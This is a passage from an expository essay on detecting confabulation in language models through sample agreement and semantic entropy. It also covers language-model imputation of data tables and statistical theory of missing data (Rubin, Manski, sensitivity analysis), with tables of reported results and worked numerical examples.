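Some of those 41 answers may not be inventions. The prompt for the AFC question, for example, did not rule out the model's reading. The 10.2 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often the model made something up. The figure still counts against entropy as a warning signal, because the best response to an ambiguous question is often to ask what the user means, and ten identical answers don't show that a question is ambiguous.

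The same problem affects programming. Some systems generate several programs from one description and ask the user a clarifying question only if the programs behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that the programs can all reflect the same interpretation of an incomplete description, so the system never asks. This happened with both closed and openly available models, at sample sizes of up to 25.

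Whether a model's samples disagree when it lacks information seems to depend on what it has learned instead. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, hundreds of dates may be about equally plausible, so its answers vary. But when an abbreviation appears without context, one expansion may be so much more common in the training text that the model gives it every time.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

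Van Buuren's string matching was workable because he limited answers to three words. In longer answers, wording varies even when the content doesn't. The best-known solution is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1. Sample one more at temperature 0.1, which serves as the model's best answer and is the one marked right or wrong.
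2. Sort the ten answers into groups by meaning. A second language model judges whether one answer, read together with the question, implies another. If each implies the other, they belong in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to add up to one, and calculate the entropy over groups: SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where c is a group.

If a model answers "Paris" six times and "It's Paris" four times, string matching gives an entropy of 0.67, while semantic entropy is zero. When answer probabilities are unavailable, as with many commercial models, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c), with similar results.

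The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. Because the year does not imply the full date, the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. The groups can also depend on the order in which the software compares the answers, according to Li and Du (2026) in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Their method lets an answer belong partly to several groups, which improved detection in their tests on models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. It did poorly with three samples and stopped improving at about ten.

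Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, entropy over exact wordings 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true 0.698. At 0.79, the wrong answer still gets the higher confidence score in about one pair out of five.

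Those 2024 results came from models such as Llama 2. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The researchers counted every kind of error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy is not designed to catch, so the score may understate how well the method detects answers that vary.

They also extended the method to longer text, using biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared three new answers to each question with the original claim. They used questions because a regenerated sentence might describe a person's family one time and their profession the next. Semantic entropy again separated true claims from false ones better than asking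 the model to check itself.

### Newer tests

Results since then vary widely, even for small models of similar size. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports these scores:

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

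For all three models, semantic entropy was least reliable on the medical questions. A warning would have been most useful on these questions, since Llama and Qwen, the two models whose medical accuracy the paper lists, each got fewer than a quarter of them right.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested the same Llama model on the same trivia benchmark and got 0.69 instead of 0.88. The two set-ups must have differed a lot, because the model answered 64 percent of the questions correctly in the first test and only 6 percent in the second. With so few correct answers, the second score is very uncertain (95 percent interval 0.50 to 0.86). The score for Qwen2.5 3B on the same test was 0.89. A method that needs much less computation, and only measures how much the samples' wording overlaps, did about as well on both models.

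*BEACON* (2026) reports an even lower score for semantic entropy, 0.595, compared with 0.825 for a combination of 31 signals. The paper proposes that combination, and developers of a new method have some freedom to choose a benchmark on which it does well.

Sampling many times may also be unnecessary. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) scores a single answer using the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token. It calculates how unusual the answer's average entropy and highest entropy would each be among answers known to be correct, and the score is the geometric mean of the two results. On ten models, including GPT-4.1, and eight question sets, the score detected errors about as well as methods that need five or more samples. This suggests that much of what disagreement between samples reveals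 is already present in the token probabilities of one answer, though a user who sees only the text has no access to those probabilities.

Semantic entropy also detects some kinds of ignorance better than others. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with real and invented names. Semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.83 at telling the two apart, while a measure of how widely activity spreads inside the network as it reads the question scored 0.94 to 0.98. Semantic entropy did better than the internal measure at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The internal measure thus seems to track whether a name is familiar, like the circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper also found that larger models were more consistent about familiar people and things, even when the consistent answer contained a made-up detail.

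### Errors that repeat

Samples can agree and all be wrong, as can draws from a bad imputation model. Disagreement is therefore a less useful warning the more often language models make the same mistake in every sample.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such a mistake a self-consistent error. They took a model's answer at temperature zero, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across models and question sets when the answers varied in meaning, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse.

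That collapse follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is zero when all the samples agree, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. The effect of model size is more informative. Tan and colleagues compared nine Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

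Suppose that, per hundred questions, a small model makes 30 errors that vary between samples and 10 that repeat, while a large model makes 10 of each. The large model is wrong half as often, but a method that relies on disagreement could catch only half of its errors, compared with three quarters of the small model's.

The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 at temperature 1, and a single alternative the rest of the time. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to about 83 percent. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) both found more errors made with certainty at temperature 0.5 than at 1. Some apparent certainty therefore comes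 from the temperature setting, and lowering the temperature can hide disagreement that a tester wants to see.

Both papers found confident errors even on questions whose answers the model had stored. In those cases, agreement between samples is misleading in a second way, because the model has the fact but lacks access to it. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "delusion" for wrong answers that a model gives with abnormally high confidence. It found delusions harder to correct than ordinary hallucinations, both by further training and by asking the model to reconsider.

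### How often agreed answers are wrong

Someone who relies on agreement between samples most needs to know how often agreed answers are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured this with data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of samples in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong in 52 percent of all cases, so agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

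The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step. Its majority answer was wrong 42 percent of the time overall, but 28 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of the samples agreed. In a smaller check on 48 questions with ten samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 42 percent of the time overall and 36 percent of the time when agreement was high.

In a more favourable example, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked several systems questions about legal documents, repeating each question 12 times. When all 12 answers agreed, they were usually right.

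| Test | Model | Agreement required | Agreed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Buuren, paragraph removed | gpt-4o-mini | All 10 samples | 43% |
| Ding, science questions | GPT-4.1 | 80% of 50 samples | 48% |
| Ding, science questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% of 10 samples | 36% |
| *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, legal documents | Gemini 3.5 Flash | All 12 samples | 14% |
| *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, legal documents | Terra | All 12 samples | 11% |
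| *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, legal documents | Sonnet | All 12 samples | 8% |

The rates differ mostly because the tasks differ. GPQA is meant to be very hard, whereas a legal question about a supplied document has its answer in the prompt. Users can't rely on any single figure to decide how far to trust agreement between samples, and a developer would have to measure its reliability on questions like the ones users ask.

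Part of the agreement between samples in Ding's results was probably due to a bias toward certain answer letters. In a test of 48 questions, reshuffling the four options cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent, although with so few questions the uncertainty is large. A few questions also seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key. A wrong answer to a GPQA question may come from faulty reasoning instead of a missing fact, in which case it is not a confabulation.

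Rewording a question does not necessarily expose a model's error. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two models on 23,170 items and altered the wording or form of each. With consistency defined by a threshold of 80 percent agreement, about 5.2 percent of the results were consistent and wrong. In 78 percent of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three altered versions, so a majority vote could not have corrected it.

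### Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used Qwen3 to isolate the effect of this reasoning. Qwen3 is an open model that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. Two sizes of the model answered each of 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems eight times.

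Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If a model gives four wrong answers, 12 three times and 15 once, C is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3), or 0.5. If all four wrong answers differ, C is zero, and a majority vote can easily discard them.

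Reasoning raised C for all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49, and the number of distinct answers fell from 542 to 334. C also rose on problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it, so problem difficulty does not explain the increase.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent. The two effects roughly cancelled, so majority voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it. A user of a reasoning model therefore sees fewer wrong answers, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose each one. The probability the model assigned to its answer was an even less stable guide to whether the answer was right. For the smaller model, a higher probability went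 with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the law school admission test and found that sampling several answers made no meaningful difference to their performance. But the strongest already scored above 97 percent on a set of 1,037 questions, so a vote among sampled answers had few errors to correct.

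These tests mostly measure reasoning, and their results may not apply to missing facts. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning often improves recall of facts a model has stored. If the model never stored the fact, reasoning might lead every sample to the same plausible guess, or it might reveal the uncertainty. Training may also affect how much samples differ. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions write less varied stories than their base models.

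### Asking a second model

One way to detect errors that a model repeats across samples is to compare it with a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. They trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer, and combined it with a classifier trained on the first model's activity. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the detection score for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

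Ding found much more overlap. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71 percent), compared with the 38 percent expected from their general preferences for certain options. With Opus 4.7, the count was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they count different questions. Tan and colleagues counted every question that one model consistently got wrong, including those the other model answered correctly, whereas Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. Ding's questions also had only three wrong options. Still, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions and gaps. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if the models were independent,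 though disagreement is still a useful warning.

### Models that fill in real datasets

Researchers can test the comparison with imputation directly by deleting known values from a dataset, having a model fill the gaps, and checking the results against the originals. They can run a similar test when a model answers a survey in place of people, if they have the real responses.

The main risk in the survey case is too little variation. Suppose 60 percent of the people in some group agree with a statement, and a researcher asks a model to answer as 1,000 members of that group. If "agree" is the model's most probable answer, all 1,000 simulated people agree at temperature zero. If the model gives "agree" a probability of 90 percent, about 900 of them agree at temperature 1. The variance of the answers is 0.24 among the real people, but zero in the first simulation and 0.09 in the second. Raising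 the temperature to about 5.4 would bring 90 percent down to 60, but the researcher could choose that setting only if she already knew the true share. Describing each simulated person in more detail might produce more varied answers, but she would still need real responses to check whether the variation matched the group's.

Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, compared five language models with six established methods for filling gaps in data tables. They took 20 public datasets, mostly medical, and nine artificial ones, and deleted 5, 10 or 20 percent of the values. They deleted values completely at random in one condition, with a probability that depended on a different column in the second, and with a probability that depended on the value itself in the third, where high values were more likely to be deleted. Each model received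 blocks of 40 rows and 10 columns and returned them with the gaps filled.

The score is the root mean squared error divided by the range of the column. An error of 0.15 means the filled values were typically off by 15 percent of the range. The table gives average errors on the public datasets for the two best language models and two established methods, MICE and missForest. MICE predicts each incomplete column in turn from the others, and missForest does the same with decision trees.

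| Method | At random, 5% / 20% missing | By another column, 5% / 20% | By the value itself, 5% / 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.150 / 0.185 | 0.211 / 0.200 | 0.333 / 0.308 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.153 / 0.188 | 0.168 / 0.196 | 0.369 / 0.345 |
| MICE | 0.174 / 0.292 | 0.211 / 0.298 | 0.426 / 0.475 |
| missForest | 0.192 / 0.242 | 0.233 / 0.283 | 0.418 / 0.453 |

Claude had a lower error than both established methods in every column. Gemini did too, except when deletion depended on another column. In that case, it tied with MICE at 5 percent missing and did slightly worse than MICE at 10 percent.

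On the artificial datasets the advantage disappeared. When deletion was random, MICE had an error of 0.169, against 0.208 for Gemini and 0.225 for Claude. When deletion depended on another column, the errors were 0.160, 0.239 and 0.257. When it depended on the value itself, all three had errors between 0.42 and 0.44.

Mangussi and colleagues conclude that the language models benefit from what they learned in training. A model may have learned how age relates to blood pressure and use that to estimate a missing reading, which is legitimate imputation. Or it may have been trained on the dataset itself and reproduce the deleted value. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the researchers asked Gemini to suggest the public datasets, reasoning that any it suggested were probably in its training data. They extend their conclusion to private data. But unlike artificial data, whose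 columns are generated numbers, a hospital's unpublished records have meaningful columns that a model could reason about.

The study also measures hallucination, by counting how often a model failed three times to return a valid table and the software had to fill the gaps with averages instead. This happened in 15 percent of cases for GPT-4.1 Nano and never for Gemini or Claude, so the paper finds no evidence of hallucination in those two. Yet the values they filled in on the same artificial data were often far from the truth. The measure misses wrong numbers in the right format, which is how confabulated values would appear in a table.

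The comparison also doesn't show whether the models convey the right amount of uncertainty. Mangussi and colleagues ran them at a temperature of 0.1, filled each gap once, and scored only the error. They used MICE with the default settings of a common software library, which also fill each gap with a single prediction. The comparison therefore tested all the leading methods on prediction, and any of them could have a low error while shrinking the spread of values in a column.

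A test of proper imputation would need few changes. The researchers could fill each table many times at temperature 1 and use Rubin's rules to estimate a quantity such as a regression slope. They could then delete different values, repeat the process, and count how often the pooled interval contained the slope from the intact table. They would still have to rule out recall, for example by using unpublished data, because a model that had memorized the deleted values would pass without imputing anything.

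## Why the reason for a gap matters

Mangussi and colleagues deleted values from data tables and had language models and established methods fill them in. All of them made their largest errors when high values were more likely to be deleted. Statisticians would expect this, because an imputation model learns from the values that are present. It works well only if the missing values resemble those, which depends on why the values are missing.

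### Three kinds of gap

The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which values are observed. Statisticians describe it by the probability of the response indicator R given the full data, and write ψ for its parameters. They distinguish three cases.

Missing completely at random: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) = P(R | ψ)

Missing at random: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) = P(R | Y_obs, ψ)

Missing not at random: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) depends on Y_mis even when Y_obs is known

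In a survey of heights, the gaps are missing completely at random if spilled coffee made some of the entries illegible. They are missing at random if women skip the question more often than men, but tall and short women skip it equally often. The name "missing at random" is misleading, because such gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as the observed data account for it. The heights are missing not at random if short people skip the question more often than tall people of the same sex.

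If spilled coffee caused the gaps, the average of the remaining heights is a fair estimate. If women skip the question more often than men, that average is too high, but the analyst can correct it by filling in the missing women's heights from those of the women who answered. If short people skip the question more often, the average is too high even after this correction, because the women who answered are taller on average than the women who did not.

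### When an analyst can ignore the mechanism

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can leave the mechanism out of her model. Let θ stand for the parameters of the data themselves, such as the mean height. The probability of everything she sees, including the pattern of gaps, is a sum over all the values that might be missing:

P(Y_obs, R | θ, ψ) = ∫ P(Y_obs, Y_mis | θ) P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) dY_mis

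If the data are missing at random, the second factor does not contain Y_mis and can move outside the integral:

P(Y_obs, R | θ, ψ) = P(R | Y_obs, ψ) × P(Y_obs | θ)

Only the last factor contains θ, so the analyst reaches the same conclusions about θ if she drops the other one.

Rubin's second condition is that θ and ψ are distinct, meaning that any value of one can occur with any value of the other. A Bayesian analyst also needs independent priors for them. If she believed that the share of people who answer a survey equals the share who have jobs, the response rate would be evidence about employment, and ignoring it would waste information. When both conditions hold, the missingness is ignorable. Rubin described them as the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always gives correct likelihood or Bayesian inferences.

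In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) report that authors after Rubin used the term for two different conditions. Rubin's own condition, which Seaman and colleagues call "realised" missing at random, requires only that the pattern of gaps that occurred be equally probable whatever the missing values are, given the observed values. The stronger condition, "everywhere" missing at random, requires the same of every pattern of gaps and every dataset that could have arisen. Several authors stated the stronger condition and cited Rubin for it.

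The difference once led two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, to disagree about a dataset with no gaps, though each was right under his own definition. In their example, a value's chance of going missing depended on the value itself, but by luck every value was present. Heitjan called the data missing at random because Rubin's condition cannot fail when nothing is missing. Diggle disagreed because the same process could have produced gaps that depended on the missing values.

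Rubin's condition is enough for likelihood or Bayesian conclusions from the dataset at hand. Claims about repeated samples, such as the claim that a 95 percent interval contains the truth 95 percent of the time, generally need the stronger condition. Seaman and colleagues also point out that ignorability, in Rubin's sense, is a property of the model an analyst assumes. That assumption may be false, and practitioners may take "ignorable" to mean they can forget that data are missing.

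### A thousand trials

In an invented example where the assumption is false, researchers run 1,000 drug trials and publish 600 of them. Of the published trials, 80 percent are positive, compared with 30 percent of the unpublished ones.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Unpublished | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The true share of positive trials is 60 percent. An analyst who sees only the published results and assumes the rest are missing at random fills the 400 gaps with about 320 positive results and estimates 80 percent. If she draws the missing results many times and allows for her uncertainty about the published rate, her 95 percent interval runs from about 78 to 82 percent. More draws would not correct the estimate. Manski shows that the estimates from all the completed datasets converge on the same value as the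 sample grows, so more trials would narrow her interval around the wrong answer.

She has ignored the fact that a trial's being unpublished is evidence about its result. The researchers published 480 of the 600 positive trials (80 percent) and 120 of the 400 negative ones (30 percent), so a positive trial had a 20 percent chance of going unpublished and a negative one a 70 percent chance. Before anyone knows whether a trial was published, the odds that it was positive are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Learning that it was not published multiplies those odds by 0.2/0.7, which lowers them to about 0.43, a probability of 30 percent.

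### Why the data cannot reveal the mechanism

The analyst might hope to find some sign of this bias in the published results, but two very different accounts fit them equally well.

| Account | Trials that are positive | Positive trials published | Negative trials published | Published results it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results affect publication | 60% | 80% | 30% | 480 positive, 120 negative |
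| Results do not affect publication | 80% | 60% | 60% | 480 positive, 120 negative |

Molenberghs (2009), in *Incomplete Data in Clinical Studies*, explains that every model in which data are missing not at random has a counterpart in which they are missing at random, and that the two fit the observed data identically. A statistician builds the counterpart by fitting the first model and then replacing its distribution of the missing values given the observed values and the pattern of gaps. The observed data cannot show whether the original distribution was right.

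Data can seem to favour one mechanism if the analyst assumes the shape of the distribution in advance. If she assumes that heights follow a bell curve and the recorded heights lack the lower tail, the data will suggest that short people did not answer. But a population with a lopsided distribution of heights could produce the same data. To learn the mechanism, she needs information from outside the data. In the case of unpublished trials, she could obtain the results of 40 chosen at random and find that about 12 were positive.

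### Shifting the imputed values

Without such information, an analyst can check how much her conclusion depends on the assumption. In the simplest sensitivity analysis, she imputes as if the data were missing at random, adds a fixed amount δ to every imputed value, and repeats the analysis for several values of δ.

*Nonignorable missing data*, a section of Van Buuren's textbook, shows how to choose plausible values for δ, the amount added to imputed values. Suppose blood pressure averages 150 mmHg in a population, and the chance that a reading is present rises from 65 percent at a pressure of 100 to 100 percent at 200. About 12 percent of readings are then missing. The missing readings average 138.6 and the observed readings average 151.6. Since even this rather extreme mechanism gives a difference of only 13, the textbook treats a δ of −5 or −10 as most likely and −20 as too extreme. If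 the imputations use good predictors, they may already reflect part of the difference, and the analyst then adds only the remainder.

In the trials example, she could lower the share of positive results she imputes to the unpublished trials. If she assumes 60, 40 or 20 percent, the overall share falls from 80 percent to 72, 64 or 56 percent. It falls to 50 percent only if she assumes 5 percent. She therefore cannot say what share of trials were positive, but she can defend the claim that most were, unless she thinks almost every unpublished trial failed.

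In 2010 a panel of the US National Research Council recommended that clinical trials always report a sensitivity analysis. Van Buuren sees much merit in the rule but objects to sensitivity analysis for its own sake. Assuming that everyone who left a study died, for example, could overturn its result even if that assumption is wildly improbable. He would prefer a careful imputation model when the analyst has no firm idea which scenarios are reasonable. But readers often cannot judge how careful the model was. Carpenter and Smuk (2021) quote a review which found that very few papers using multiple imputation gave full details of their approach and assumptions.

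*Random Indicator Imputation for Missing Not At Random Data* (Jolani and van Buuren, 2024) proposes a method that aims to estimate δ from the data instead of having the user choose it. The result Molenberghs describes implies that such an estimate must still rest partly on assumptions that the observed data cannot confirm.

### Bounds without assumptions

Manski recommends that researchers start by assuming nothing about the missing values. The share of positive trials is lowest if every unpublished trial was negative and highest if every one was positive:

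lowest = P(positive | published) × P(published) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

highest = 0.48 + P(unpublished) = 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88

The true figure, 60 percent, lies between these bounds. The distance between them equals the share of trials that are missing, so it does not shrink as the number of trials grows. If the analyst has to report a single number, Manski suggests the midpoint, here 68 percent, because it minimizes the largest possible error. The midpoint can be wrong by at most 20 percentage points, whereas the imputed figure of 80 percent could be wrong by 32.

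His main example is the poverty rate among US families. The Census Bureau fills the gaps with answers from similar respondents, as it does in its housing survey.

| Year | Families interviewed | Share with missing data | Poverty rate, no assumptions | Poverty rate, imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 89,063 | 0.436 | 0.110 to 0.315 | 0.146 |
| 2011 | 86,038 | 0.384 | 0.139 to 0.339 | 0.176 |

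The gap between the bounds is smaller than the share of families with missing data, presumably because many of these families reported enough other income to show that they were not poor. The imputed figures rise by three percentage points in ten years. Without assumptions about the missing data, the change in the rate could be anywhere from a fall of 17.6 points to a rise of 22.9.

Defenders of imputation reply that such bounds are often too wide to act on, and an election poll supports their point. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which 1,532 voters responded out of more than 113,000 called, a rate of about 1.4 percent. Of those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, and the pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points.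 Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, Trump's share could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Dominitz and Manski propose that pollsters report a "total margin of error", which is about 49 points for this poll.

Real polls do much better than that. According to *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a blog post, the total error of election polls from 1998 to 2014 was about twice what their reported margins implied. The post also relays reader Raphael Nishimura's caution that this ratio does not generalise. Very large surveys without random sampling report small margins but tend to have larger total errors than small, careful ones. Pollsters can also check their assumptions against election results every few years, whereas an analyst of unpublished trials may never learn the outcomes.

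An analyst can take a middle course between assuming that data are missing at random and assuming nothing. *Modeling Differential Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Little and Gelman, 1997) discusses using prior distributions to weaken the usual assumption for yes-or-no questions. In the trials example, an analyst might be confident that researchers are two to three times as likely to publish a positive trial as a negative one. The share of positive trials would then have to lie between 57 and 67 percent, a range that contains the true share and is narrow enough to be useful.

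### How facts go missing from training text

Applying these ideas to a language model's knowledge extends the theory. Van Buuren leaves the mechanisms for future work, and the gaps in his own experiment are close to the harmless kind. He kept a fixed proportion of each paragraph, so whether a sentence was removed depended on its position, regardless of its content.

For a language model, Y can stand for facts about the world and R for whether the training text contains each one. The mechanism is whatever determines which facts people write down and which texts developers collect. The observed data are the rest of the training text and the user's question.

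Whether people write a fact down depends partly on what the fact is, which creates a distortion linguists call reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the standard example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's colour less often if it has one typical colour than if it comes in several. Because of this dependence, the omitted facts are missing not at random.

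Kamath and colleagues studied the effect in models trained on images with captions. They estimate that in LAION-2B, a huge collection from the web, only 0.1 percent of captions describe where objects are relative to each other, and 0.1 percent describe what is absent. Someone captioning a photo of a dog and a cat does not mention that there are no parrots. On questions about position, number, absence and time, openly available models scored on average 54 points below people. The models they studied most closely date from 2024 or earlier. Training on more data, adding parameters and including captions from other languages did not solve the problem, but collecting captions from annotators told to record such details helped. Similarly, a few unpublished results would have helped the analyst of the trials, while more published ones would not.

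Scale can still overcome some reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked large text models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can correct certain distortions (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022). A plausible reason is that a large corpus also contains indirect evidence, such as dictionaries and children's books that state the obvious. *Nonignorable missing data* similarly advises analysts to exhaust the available predictors before turning to a special model of the missingness mechanism.

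Reporting bias may skew confabulations. Biographies mostly describe people who did something notable. If a model draws on them to fill gaps in an obscure researcher's life story, it will probably invent too many prizes and too few uneventful years.

### Five missing facts

Manski's bounds don't help with a single missing fact. The whole answer is missing, so without assumptions every birthday remains possible. Any reply more specific than "I don't know" therefore relies on an assumption, and how reasonable that assumption is varies greatly by question.

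| Missing fact | Is silence evidence? | Is being asked informative? |
|---|---|---|
| An obscure person's birthday | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| A conviction that nobody reported | Yes, against a conviction | Sometimes |
| The result of an unpublished trial | Yes, against a positive result | It shows that the trial exists |
| An event after the training cutoff | No | Often |
| The life of an invented person | Yes, against the person's existence | Yes, but it can mislead |

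Whether a person's birthday appears in the training text depends on how well known they are, and hardly at all on the date itself. The gap is therefore close to ignorable, and known birthdays are a fair guide to unknown ones. But known birthdays show only that all dates are about equally common, so a model that correctly assumes ignorable missingness will still almost always be wrong when it names a day.

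How strongly a lack of news reports suggests that someone has no criminal conviction depends on who the person is. Suppose 2 percent of senators and 2 percent of private citizens have a fraud conviction. If journalists report 95 percent of senators' convictions but only 10 percent of private citizens', the absence of a report lowers the probability of a conviction from 2 percent to 0.1 percent for a senator, but only to 1.8 percent for a private citizen. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) describes the same principle in language learning, where the absence of a form is stronger evidence the more a learner expected to hear it.

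Copying from similar cases would be a serious mistake when the missing fact is a private citizen's criminal record. Texts that discuss such records exist mostly because there was a conviction, so a model that imitates them will tend to invent one. The reason for the question also matters. An employer who checks every applicant reveals nothing about this one by asking, while a neighbour may ask because of a rumour. The wording can also mislead. "What was she convicted of?" presupposes a conviction, and a model that treats this as an observed fact may impute an offence when there was none.

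In the trials example, failure to publish lowered the probability of a positive result from 60 to 30 percent. Absence from a model's training text is weaker evidence, because a missing trial may still have been published. Suppose the developer's collection lacks half of all published trials, whatever their results. A positive trial is then absent 60 percent of the time and a negative one 85 percent of the time, so absence lowers the probability of a positive result only to 51 percent. To draw the right inference from a trial's absence, the model would have to account for both how researchers publish and how the developer gathers text.

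Events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, are missing because of when they happened. Given the date, the gap does not depend on what happened, so it formally meets the definition of missing at random. But the model has no observed cases from that period and must extrapolate. *Nonignorable missing data* lists truncated data among the cases where analysts should doubt ignorability. The lack of any record of a later event is not evidence that it did not happen, since the training text could not have mentioned it. A question such as "Who won the election in March?" is some evidence that an election took place, and a model is wrong to deny it just because it has no record of one.

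If a person is invented, Y_mis does not exist and the three definitions do not apply, but the absence of text about the person can still be evidence that they are fictitious. If a user asks about a chemist who supposedly won a Nobel Prize, the absence of any text about her almost proves that she is fictitious, but it would be very weak evidence that a village baker is.

The best response to an unfamiliar name also depends on who is asking. Suppose a model has seen text about 70 percent of the real people users ask about, and 99 percent of the names in users' questions belong to real people. An unfamiliar name then has a 97 percent chance of being real, so "I don't know this person" is a better answer than "there is no such person". If a tester has invented half of the names, the chance falls to 23 percent.

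### Whether models can reason from silence

Models would need to judge when missing information counts as evidence, and some struggle with this even when the relevant text is in the prompt. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *When Absence Is Evidence* with 2,500 pairs of artificial examples. In their illustration, a user asks whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and no title in the prompt does. If the prompt contains the conference's complete index, the right answer is no. If it contains only the top 20 search results, or the complete index of one track, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

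The two versions in each pair contained the same question and facts and differed only in the coverage of the evidence. Min and colleagues tested three models with a plain prompt and with a prompt that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Wrongly answered no (plain / rule and reasoning) | Wrongly answered unknown (plain / rule and reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% / 27.9% | 21.6% / 4.4% |
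| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% / 12.4% | 11.8% / 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% / 24.8% | 0.9% / 4.9% |

With the plain prompt, all three models treated incomplete evidence as complete more often than the reverse. The rule and the reasoning helped, but a further instruction to prefer "unknown" when in doubt partly exchanged one error for the other. Adding it to the rule alone cut Qwen's false denials from 26.9 to 13.0 percent but raised its unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13.2 to 30.6 percent.

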